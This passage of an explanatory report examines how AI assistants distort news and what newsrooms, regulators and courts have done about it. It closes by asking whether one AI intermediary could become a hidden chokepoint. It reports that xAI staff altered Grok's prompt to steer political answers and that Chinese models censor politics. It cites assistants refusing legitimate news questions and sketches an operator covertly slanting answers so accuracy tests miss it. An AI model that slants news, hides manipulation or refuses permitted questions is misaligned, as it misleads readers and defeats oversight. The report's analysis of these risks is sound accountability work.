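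The 42% figure measures what people expect they would do after learning of an error. In daily life, a reader first has to notice the error and then connect it with the outlet named beside it. If she then reads the outlet's own report, she may find that the newsroom was right and blame the assistant instead. A reader who never notices the error won't trust the BBC any less, but she will keep believing something false that she thinks the BBC reported.

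Well-known outlets show little sign so far of having suffered badly from chatbots' errors. General trust in news fell by three percentage points in the Reuters Institute's latest survey, to the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015, but trust in the most widely used news brands held up better. However, only one person in ten uses chatbots for news each week, so any damage could still be too small for such a survey to detect.

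## What has been done to correct or prevent distortion?

Readers miss many of the errors in AI answers, so preventing errors is mostly up to AI companies, newsrooms, regulators and courts. Apple's remedy was the crudest and worked most completely. In January 2025 it stopped its false news summaries by switching off all of them, and it brought summaries back within the year. By December 2026 Britain had a binding rule on how Google credits publishers in its AI search features, and a German court had ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers. Neither measure sets a general standard of accuracy for AI answers about the news.

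### What a good answer would contain

The BBC and EBU wrote their October 2025 toolkit partly for the companies that build assistants. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* names four components of a good answer to a news question:

- Accuracy: the facts are right and current, and quotations match the cited source word for word
- Context: the answer includes the facts and viewpoints a reader needs, and conveys how certain each claim is
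- Opinion and fact: the answer credits opinions to the people who hold them and marks any view of its own
- Sourcing: each key claim has a relevant source that the reader can open and check

The list of 38 errors helps developers work out what needs fixing. When Spain's RTVE asked about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT wrote that her party colleague Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". When the Dutch broadcasters asked about Elon Musk's salute, Perplexity linked to the satirical site De Speld without identifying it as satire. The first error calls for closer paraphrasing and the second for a better choice of sources. Some errors on the list are too obvious to mislead anyone, such as the guide to restaurants in Kyiv that ChatGPT gave Ukraine's Suspilne when asked why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD party.

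Fixing one error can cause another. An answer needs sources for its key claims, but it can also cite too many. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Gemini gave 20 sources, including eight for a list of symptoms that a single page could have covered. The toolkit also faults assistants for sounding too sure and for refusing legitimate questions. ChatGPT stated in its own voice that Le Pen's situation was "a turning point in French politics". When Belgium's RTBF asked Copilot about Musk's salute, it said it would check and then gave no answer. A developer who makes an assistant more cautious will probably get fewer overconfident answers but more refusals, and the toolkit has no formula for balancing the two.

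No company has to follow the toolkit, and there is little public evidence of whether any has. The toolkit can't have caused the fall in serious faults between the BBC's two tests, because the BBC had finished both tests before it came out.

### Better search, stated doubt and more links

Better retrieval could probably prevent more errors than any other technical change, since Suzgun and colleagues traced most wrong answers to the search. But it doesn't prevent errors when an assistant finds the right page and misreports it. When the Swedish-language service of Finland's Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited a source that named Leo XIV but still answered Francis.

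Software could catch some of these errors by searching the cited page for each quotation in a finished answer and removing the quotation marks if it found no match. This check would have exposed the two quotations that Perplexity made up about the Birmingham bin strike. It would have missed ChatGPT's error about the Ukrainian minerals deal, because "balanced and fair" was in the source but ChatGPT credited it to the wrong person. It would also remove the marks from accurately translated quotations, since a French version of a quotation doesn't appear in an English article.

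Admitting doubt would help most when sources disagree. GPT-5's answer to the Hindi-speaking user could have included the range of estimates for India's share of merchant mariners, from 7% to 12%. A standing notice that AI makes mistakes is no substitute for that. But companies have a reason not to make their models admit doubt, because the tests they compete on usually reward guessing.

The companies have said more about links than about either of these remedies. In a February 2025 reply to the BBC, quoted by DW, OpenAI mentioned "clear links, and attribution". Google has since made links more frequent and prominent in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational version of Search, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. It has also added rows of recent articles. Its Preferred Sources feature, which lets people pick the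 sites they trust most, has grown sevenfold in 2026.

A link can help readers discover an error only if they open it. International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes an independent check of ten sites in November 2026, which found that readers clicked on 2.7% of the links they saw in Google's AI features and 7.1% of those in ordinary results. Google counters that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click rate there than from Search overall. Both claims could be true, because click rates vary by type of page. They often reach 13% to 21% for login pages and free tools, and are close to zero for pages that define a term. These rates don't show how many people clicked to check a fact.

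### The newsrooms' five principles

In May 2025 the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) launched News Integrity in the Age of AI, an initiative that thousands of public and private news organisations have joined. Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, summarises the initiative's five principles: AI companies should use news only with permission, pay fairly for it, make their answers accurate and their sources clear, reflect the variety of news media, and enter formal talks with news organisations.

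Only two of the principles deal directly with distortion. The one on accuracy and sources covers false facts and wrong attributions, and the one on variety covers the omission of outlets. Permission and payment would give newsrooms more control and money, but they could make some answers worse, because an assistant that lacks permission to use the best report may answer from a poorer one.

News organisations endorse the principles, but AI companies would have to carry them out. According to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, Vincent Peyregne, called the related campaign "an invitation to collaborate", which the companies are free to decline. EBU and BBC (2025) wrote in the foreword to their study that the EBU was talking to the big technology companies on its members' behalf. They proposed a formal dialogue to develop standards of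 safety, accuracy and transparency. No agreed standard seems to have followed.

The EBU has also asked for legal measures. At a side event of the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, it called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). But it formally asked the Dialogue only for national AI frameworks to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor". That recognition would raise the standing of the EBU's members but wouldn't oblige anyone to correct a false answer.

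### Britain's rule for Google

The strongest rule so far comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google alone. On 28 January 2026 it proposed a rule on publishers' content, and it imposed the final version on 3 June. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December.

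The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains what changed between the proposal and the decision. In it, "grounding" means using retrieved pages to write an answer.

| Subject | Proposal, January 2026 | Final rule, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' right to withhold content | Covered grounding in Search, and training and grounding elsewhere | Covers training, fine-tuning and grounding, in Search and elsewhere |
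| Credit to sources | "Sufficient" attribution | Clear and accurate attribution, with a clear way to reach the source |
| Accuracy | Google would have to ensure and measure the factuality of its answers | Google should explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality |

The final rule is stricter about credit but weaker about accuracy. The CMA dropped its reference to factuality metrics partly because AI answers are "inherently probabilistic" and can't always be completely accurate. It also worried that publishing error rates would put Google at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't have to publish theirs. The CMA added that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. This reason is less convincing, because such evidence is hard to gather when none of the companies has to publish its error rate.

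The duty to credit sources could reduce false attributions and missing links. But it requires only "reasonable steps", and Google may also consider the user's experience and the look of the page. A single AI Overview that falsely credited the *Harwick Courier* with a claim about toxic emissions would therefore probably not break the rule, though a persistent pattern of such errors might.

Some publishers wanted a way to demand corrections when Google misattributes their work. The CMA refused because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Google's answers and to publishers' new right to withdraw an affected page. Withdrawing a page is a poor way to correct an answer. If the *Courier* withdrew its report on the incinerator, Google could still use the council's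 old press release and give readers a less accurate answer. Google itself argued that withdrawing single pages wouldn't solve systemic errors, since its AI doesn't give the same answer every time.

The rule also leaves out most of the assistants in the EBU study. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026). Publishers can stop Google from using pages in Gemini that it collected for Search, but Google's duty to credit sources applies only within Search. Gemini had the worst sourcing record in the study. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity are outside the rule because the designation concerns only Google.

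It is too early to tell whether the rule has reduced distortion. Google opened its opt-out to sites worldwide on 31 August 2026, but a publisher can't leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. The control for single pages is due by 3 March 2027. Chris Dicker, who runs the British publisher Candr Media, told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until Google revealed how many clicks its AI features produce. After Google released those figures on 1 December, the head of search at one news publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing*, "I'd rather be there than not."

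A second rule, which the CMA imposed on 17 June, covers the choice of sources. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This could help an outlet that Google leaves out unfairly, but it doesn't affect how the AI rewrites the pages it does use.

### Google's own words

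A court in Munich has gone further than the CMA by holding Google responsible for the content of an AI Overview. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the overview had falsely described a publishing business as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. Two Munich publishing companies went to court, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. On 28 May 2026, the court granted a temporary injunction against Google.

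Search engines usually have some protection when they link to other people's false statements. The court ruled that this protection didn't apply because the overview combined material from several sources into an answer that none of them contained. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, as Connor reported for DW. They ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final.

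Under the British rule, the CMA wants clear links partly so that readers can check an answer, but the Munich court held that the chance to check doesn't excuse a false statement. The court's view is more realistic, given how few people click the links.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. The company says that Google's AI Overviews and autocomplete falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025), the company says it lost contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counts the case among at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. No judgment in the case seems to have been reported.

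Defamation law can reach only a small share of distortions, because someone has to suffer harm, learn of the false statement and be able to afford a lawsuit. Copilot's claim that a bird flu vaccine trial from 2006 was still under way could mislead thousands of people without damaging anyone's reputation. Neither the Munich companies nor Wolf River complained of a false report credited to a newsroom. A newsroom such as the BBC would have to argue that having its name above someone else's mistake harmed it.

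European Union law offers newsrooms little direct help. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce risks to public debate and media pluralism, but that duty covers the service as a whole and doesn't give a newspaper the right to have a particular answer corrected. The EBU has pressed EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. The CMA notes that the European Commission is also investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI is anticompetitive, but that case is about how Google treats publishers rather than how accurately it reports the news.

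| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Distortion it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| CMA rule on publishers' content | In force, except for single-page controls | False or missing credit in Google's AI search features |
| CMA rule on fair ranking | Imposed in June 2026 | Unfair omission of an outlet |
| CMA rule on users' choice of search service | Proposal; consultation closed on 9 October | None directly |
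| Munich injunction | Granted in May 2026; Google said it would appeal | Repetition of particular false claims |
| Wolf River's lawsuit | No reported judgment | Particular false claims about the company |
| European Commission investigation | Open when the CMA cited it in June 2026 | None directly |
| IPPR's call for source labels and compulsory payment | Proposal | Missing or unclear credit |

City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports the proposals that the IPPR, a think tank, made when it published its study of which outlets AI tools cite.

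### Correcting an answer that left no record

The *Courier* can correct an article once for all its later readers, but an AI company has no single text to correct. It can change the model, the search index or the instructions the model receives, but it can't be sure that the next answer will be better.

The Munich case shows how unreliable correction can be. The publishers' evidence included answers from three searches. The second, on 26 January 2026, produced much the same accusations as the first, and so did the third, on 10 February, even though the publishers had by then sent Google a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The error did at least recur often enough for them to document it. Wolf River, by contrast, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and learned of the false claim from former customers. A newsroom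 may get no such signal when an assistant misreports one of its stories.

Google's new figures for publishers don't show whether AI answers report a story accurately. Suppose Google shows a link to the *Courier*'s incinerator story in 4,000 AI answers. At a click rate of 2.7%, about 108 readers would open the article. The *Courier* could learn both numbers, but it couldn't tell whether the answers described the permit as suspended or scrapped.

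It also couldn't see what people had asked. Google says that questions to its AI features are longer, more conversational and often unique, so revealing them would breach its privacy standards, according to MediaNews' *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce* (2026). Publishers instead get groups of similar queries, and only those in which their pages appeared more than 100 times, so a small paper may get few of them.

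Google's concern about privacy is reasonable, because a public archive of answers would expose what people had asked about their health, money or neighbours. But a regulator could examine a sample in confidence. The CMA has formal powers to gather evidence from Google and could perhaps use them to find out how often AI Overviews credit a newsroom with something it didn't report. Independent audits avoid the privacy problem because researchers write the questions themselves, but such audits can't show what real users received.

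Readers who have already seen a false answer are harder to reach. An assistant that stores conversations could in principle add a correction to the old conversation, much as a newspaper adds a note to an article. The company would first have to discover the error and then find every answer that contained it, however it was worded.

### The danger to press freedom

Rules about how software presents the news could also help a government control it. A ministry that can order "accurate" or "balanced" answers could use that power to hide reporting that embarrassed it, and readers might never know. The EBU's request for public service media to become a trust anchor carries a similar risk. It would work well where the public broadcaster is independent, but where the government controls the broadcaster, it could give propaganda a privileged place in every answer.

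The British and German measures mostly avoid this danger. The CMA regulates who gets credit for a report but doesn't judge whether the report is true or fair. Its ranking rule requires objective criteria without naming any outlet that Google must favour. The Munich court did rule on the truth of a statement, but at the request of the companies it harmed, much as a court would if a newspaper had printed the statement.

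Legal liability could still suppress accurate reporting if companies respond by avoiding risky subjects. Copilot has already refused to discuss the accusations against the Norwegian doctor in the Frosta case. Companies that fear lawsuits might refuse far more questions about people accused of crimes. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure to refuse by making companies liable only for falsehoods they have already been warned about. Under that rule, Google would still have been liable for the answer it gave about the Munich publishers on 10 February.

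## What do these cases show about a single chokepoint for news?

A government that slipped its own version of events into AI answers would do limited harm if people also read other versions. It could do far more if one AI intermediary supplied most of a country's news. Such an intermediary would be a chokepoint, because whoever controlled it could change what most people read. The argument that this could happen without anyone noticing has five premises:

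1. Most people rely on one intermediary for news.
2. It rewrites the news instead of linking to it.
3. Readers rarely compare its version with the original.
4. Outsiders can't see what it showed each reader.
5. Someone with control over it wants to alter the news. This could be a company, a government or the AI itself, if AI systems come to have aims of their own.

The full danger arises only when all five conditions hold. A dishonest intermediary with a small audience would soon contradict what everyone else had read. If an intermediary with a huge audience were honest, any falsehoods it spread would be mistakes.

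### Reliance on one intermediary

Hardly anyone relies mainly on chatbots for news so far. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 18% of self-described "news lovers" and 7% of casual consumers used them for news weekly, according to The Decoder. The higher use among news lovers suggests that many users probably add a chatbot to several other sources. Search summaries reach far more people, but ordinary links still appear below them.

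But the market for assistants is already concentrated. Suzgun and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 and that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it in under three years. Most of them don't use it for news, but they could start without installing anything. ChatGPT has this lead even though GPT-5 was the least accurate of the newer models in the test on same-day BBC stories. Competition can't easily push people towards the most accurate assistant if they can't tell which one that is.

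Counting brands also overstates how much choice people have. Google runs AI Overviews, the Gemini assistant and the summarizer in Chrome, and it helped Apple develop the newest models for its devices. Someone who reads an AI Overview, a Chrome summary and a summarized iPhone notification in one day has used three products, but Google may have helped build all of them. City AM reported that the IPPR called AI companies de facto editors and warned that power was becoming concentrated in a few of them.

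### Rewriting, checking and records

AI summaries and answers rewrite the news by design, and few readers click through to check the result. Both premises therefore hold for people who use these products, whatever share of the public they make up.

The premise about outsiders mostly holds too. Nobody outside Apple could count its false headlines, because each phone generated its own. Assistants also draw on different sources for the same questions, and a reader of one answer can't see that. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited BBC News heavily for every service except Hindi, while Claude often relied on the site Zerkalo for Russian questions and cited no *Guardian* articles for four of the six services. Of the newer products they tested, only Grok and Claude had published default instructions that the researchers could quote. Outsiders can still test an assistant with their own questions,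 but they can't see the answers a particular reader got.

### The value of a second intermediary

A hypothetical calculation shows what people would lose with a single intermediary. Suppose two assistants each misreport 10% of stories and their errors are independent. Both are right about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of stories, and both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Exactly one is wrong about the other 18%. Someone who reads both will see them disagree about those stories and can open the original to find out why. Someone who reads only one will be misinformed about 10% of stories, with no disagreement to alert them.

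Real assistants don't make their mistakes independently. When Suzgun and colleagues asked about Hindi news, assistants from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The more accurate models' errors were more alike, even across companies. If that pattern continues, assistants will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but checking one against another will catch a smaller share of them.

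To include this in the calculation, suppose that when one assistant misreports a story, the other also misreports it 50% of the time, and that they give the same wrong version in 60% of the stories they both misreport.

| Share of stories | One assistant | Two with independent errors | Two with related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported correctly by every assistant used | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Visible disagreement | 0% | 18.4% | 12% |
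| Same error, no disagreement | 10% | 0.6% | 3% |

(The 18.4% includes the rare stories that both assistants get wrong in different ways.) Related errors make the second assistant less useful, but it still cuts hidden errors from 10% to 3%. If both products used the same model and search system, their errors could be nearly identical, and hidden errors would rise back towards 10%. The benefit of a second assistant therefore depends on how independent it is of the first, and the number of brands is a poor guide to that.

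The 60% figure comes from questions with only three wrong options. Written answers can go wrong in many more ways, so exact matches should be rarer, but two assistants that find the same bad page may well repeat its mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested a different task, forecasting, and found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training text and similar training methods as causes.

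*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns against reading too much into such numbers. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, and the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement a researcher expects. This is a fair criticism of claims that AI companies have made their models too alike, but it matters less to a reader. When two assistants make the same mistake, for whatever reason, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

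A second assistant can help even people who use only one, because a rival company, a reporter or a single suspicious user can compare the two assistants' answers and publish the differences.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Companies have already steered their AI assistants' political answers, or at least let their staff do so. An assistant receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and changing these instructions can affect every user at once. The best-documented examples involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI.

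In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. In another post, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to The Decoder (2025), he also called the change "obviously not in line with our values", and xAI reversed it after users complained.

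The instruction excluded sources before Grok wrote anything, so every sentence in the answer could have matched the page it cited and passed a citation check.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies but didn't reveal what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change,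 IT-Online reports.

xAI made a third change without calling it a mistake. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users accused the assistant of tilting to the right, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. A newsroom would have particular reason to object to this instruction, since it concerns how an assistant should treat the reporting it summarizes.

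Outsiders can't verify xAI's account of the first two changes. If it is true, one employee could alter political answers for all of Grok's users without approval. Otherwise, someone more senior wanted the changes. Either way, people inside the company could steer the answers, and the February change protected the company's owner.

Controlling the prompt still doesn't give a company full control over the answers. Grok has often contradicted Musk's opinions on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A model's training seems to limit how much its owner's views affect its answers. But a company also controls the training and the search, and neither shows up in a published prompt.

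### State censorship in Chinese assistants

The Chinese government requires AI assistants to leave some things out. Rules that took effect in August 2023 forbid AI services from producing content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events or people the government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

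A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but other responses gave no such warning. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Another misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the American models on this measure, so the Chinese and American models differed more clearly in how often they refused to answer.

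Pan and Xu tested whether weaker technology or different training text could explain the gap. It shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse. Asking in English made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 rules and refused least. The researchers caution that these results don't prove the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

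Several assistants compete in China, but the same regulator oversees them all. Adding another would do little for a reader who wants to know about Liu Xiaobo. The calculation with two assistants assumed that nobody could give both the same order. RSF tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. In RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the head of its investigation desk calls such models a "state‑of‑the‑art instrument" of control. RSF campaigns against censorship, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with that description.

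### Slants that no company ordered

A government can also affect foreign assistants without giving orders, because the assistants learn from text that the government helped to produce. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a study in *Nature* that searched a large public training dataset for text from Chinese state-coordinated media. More than 3.1 million documents shared substantial wording with that media. They made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part, and up to 23% of the documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would have missed most of them.

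The researchers then gave a small open model extra training on such text. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, the model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A comparison across 37 countries showed a similar link between state control of the media and more favourable answers in the national language, though it can't establish the cause.

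Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said the results are "not evidence" that AI companies set out to please those governments. She added that powerful actors now have a new reason to think strategically about what they publish online. A state may be able to influence a chokepoint without owning it.

Foreign speech laws may affect Western models too. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models to write criticism of political leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, according to Osmonbekov. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. The researchers ran the test from Australia, so it shows that one country's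 restrictions can reach users elsewhere, although writing a flyer isn't reporting the news. It also shows the value of having several models, because a user refused by one could have turned to another.

No documented case seems to show an assistant slanting the news to serve its own aims, so that part of the fifth premise remains a conjecture about future systems. But a slant would look the same to a reader whether it came from training text, an employee's instruction or the AI's own aims. In each case, comparing assistants would help expose the slant, unless the other assistants shared it.

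### Slanted summaries and readers' beliefs

Altering a summary matters only if it changes what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested this with 2,004 American adults in April 2025 (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some people also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no facts to those already on the page.

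Compared with no summary, summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary. Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but any effects of the benefit summaries on these were too small to distinguish from chance. People trusted both kinds of summary about equally. The experiment didn't test whether they would have trusted a balanced summary more.

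Even a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation could decide a close vote. Suppose a country is split 50–50 on a proposal and opinions follow a bell curve. If everyone moved that far in one direction, the split would be about 60–40. This is a worst case, because it assumes that everyone reads the same one-sided summary, nobody hears the other side and the effect lasts. Xu and colleagues questioned people right after they saw the page, which had made-up web addresses and no working links.

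Obvious bias is easier to resist than subtle bias. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Grok, which posted racist and antisemitic material after xAI changed its instructions to allow "politically incorrect" claims. The paper's experiment studied summaries that were accurate but slanted. In it, 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, then gave their opinions on related issues on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

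| Summary that people read | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

GPT-4o summaries written without political instructions left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, though the difference was no longer clear when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analyzed separately. The deliberately liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups, while the conservative ones clearly shifted only conservatives' opinions. Shu and colleagues tested only two events, both historical, and the effects may differ for current news because readers have often heard about it elsewhere.

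The size of a change to the text also matters. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had AI rewrite liberal news articles to make them more acceptable to conservatives. Reframing the issue changed how conservative readers judged the articles, but swapping individual words for synonyms had no detectable effect. A manipulator who only softened adjectives might achieve little. Reframing a story would work better, but it would also leave a larger difference for someone to find by comparing the summary with the original. AI models simulating readers overestimated some of the effects, so a company that tested a slant only on such models could misjudge its effect on people.

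### Accident and intent

Most of the errors that journalists and researchers have caught were scattered, and many were obvious to anyone who knew the story. Apple's software called Rafael Nadal Brazilian, and three assistants named a dead pope as the current one. Accidents like these don't favour anyone in particular.

A deliberate change could be small, consistent and limited to a few subjects. If the owner of the Harwick incinerator also controlled the town's only AI assistant, he could have it report that a judge had suspended the permit until March but always leave out that she had called the air-quality study "too thin to rely on". A resident who checked the answer would find everything it said in the *Courier*.

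Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss even a cruder scheme. Imagine an assistant that gets 10% of all answers wrong by accident, and an owner who falsifies every answer about his own businesses, which come up in 1% of questions. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.9%. In a test with 2,100 questions, as many as Suzgun and colleagues asked, the margin of error on a 10% rate is about 1.3 points either way, so testers couldn't tell the increase from chance. Only about 21 of the questions would concern the owner, and testers would have to suspect him already to check those separately and find that all the answers were wrong.

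Browser summaries can be accurate and still slanted. Of the three browsers that Xia and colleagues tested, Microsoft's Edge was the most accurate, with 88.3% of its sentences supported by the article, compared with 76.6% for Chrome. But Edge toned down the ideology of 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides almost equally. Nothing suggests that Microsoft intended this, and differences in the articles may explain part of it. A ranking by accuracy would not have shown Edge's uneven treatment, which stood out partly because the researchers could compare Edge with two other browsers.

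The Grok cases may make steering seem easier to detect than it is. In February, users could read the instruction, and in May, Grok raised South Africa in conversations about other things. A more careful operator would have avoided both mistakes. Nobody knows how many operators have steered a chatbot more carefully, because a successful manipulation would not be among the known cases.

That uncertainty isn't evidence that hidden manipulation is common. A company that tried it would need the engineers involved to keep quiet, and exposure could harm it far more than a favourable summary would help. Still, the usual tests would be poor at catching manipulation, which is a reason to design better ones.

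### The case against the worry

The strongest evidence against an approaching chokepoint is that people can still choose among assistants from several companies, and these assistants differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how positive the descriptions were. The models differed between regions such as China, Russia and the West, and American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. A reader who consults several of them would get some of the variety that a newsstand offers. These differences also make it hard to say which of the 19 a single neutral assistant for everybody should resemble.

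The original reports are also still online in most countries. Anyone who doubts an answer can look them up, and only a few people need to do so to expose a serious distortion. News has had powerful gatekeepers before. A broadcaster with a monopoly could slant its bulletins, but everyone heard the same ones, and critics could record them.

Assistants can also weaken existing chokepoints. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% use them to translate it into their preferred language and 35% to combine reports from several outlets, according to The Decoder. Using them to check a source's reliability is especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. Chatbots also debunked most of the state propaganda in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. An imperfect foreign assistant could be a clear improvement for someone whose only alternative is a government television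 channel.

These are good reasons to doubt that a chokepoint exists now, but the conditions they describe could change. The argument for a chokepoint rests on the premise that competition, available originals and varied habits would be missing. The benefits to people under censorship also depend on a foreign assistant being available and independent. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and the *Nature* study suggests that even a foreign model may be more favorable to a government when it answers in that country's language.

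### Changes that would create or prevent a chokepoint

Device defaults could create a chokepoint that nobody chose, because a person who buys a phone with a built-in assistant may never install another. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (2026), a study of political answers in Brazil, already describes language models as "de facto default options in search engines". The CMA's proposed rule on users' choice of search service could keep more providers in use.

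Mergers would have a similar effect, and so would deals in which one company supplies the model behind several brands. Regulators who only count apps could miss these deals. A better test would be to ask each product the same news questions and measure how often they make the same mistake. If two supposed rivals almost always made the same mistakes, readers would in practice have one source.

An assistant that adjusts a story to each person's interests and reading level might bring news to people who otherwise avoid it. But it would also make a slant harder to prove, because two people who get different answers may attribute the difference to personalisation. An operator could then slant only the answers given to undecided voters and give journalists accurate ones. A chokepoint could therefore exist even if no two readers saw the same text. The Decoder warns that such personalisation erodes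 the information people have in common.

Openness about how assistants work would counter this. After May 2025, xAI let outsiders follow changes to Grok's prompts, and other companies could do the same. A published prompt proves little unless someone can confirm that the product uses it, so independent inspectors would need access to the running system. Testing assistants with questions about their makers' owners, investors and legal disputes would be cheaper than inspection, and would cover the topics where a company is most likely to have a motive to alter the news.

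Newsroom closures may be the hardest change to reverse. A second assistant is useful because it can disagree with the first, and a reader can then check the original report to see which is right. If the *Courier* had closed, there might have been no reporter in court to hear the judge criticise the council's study. Ten competing assistants could then all have found the council's old press release and told Harwick's residents that the incinerator would open in the autumn.
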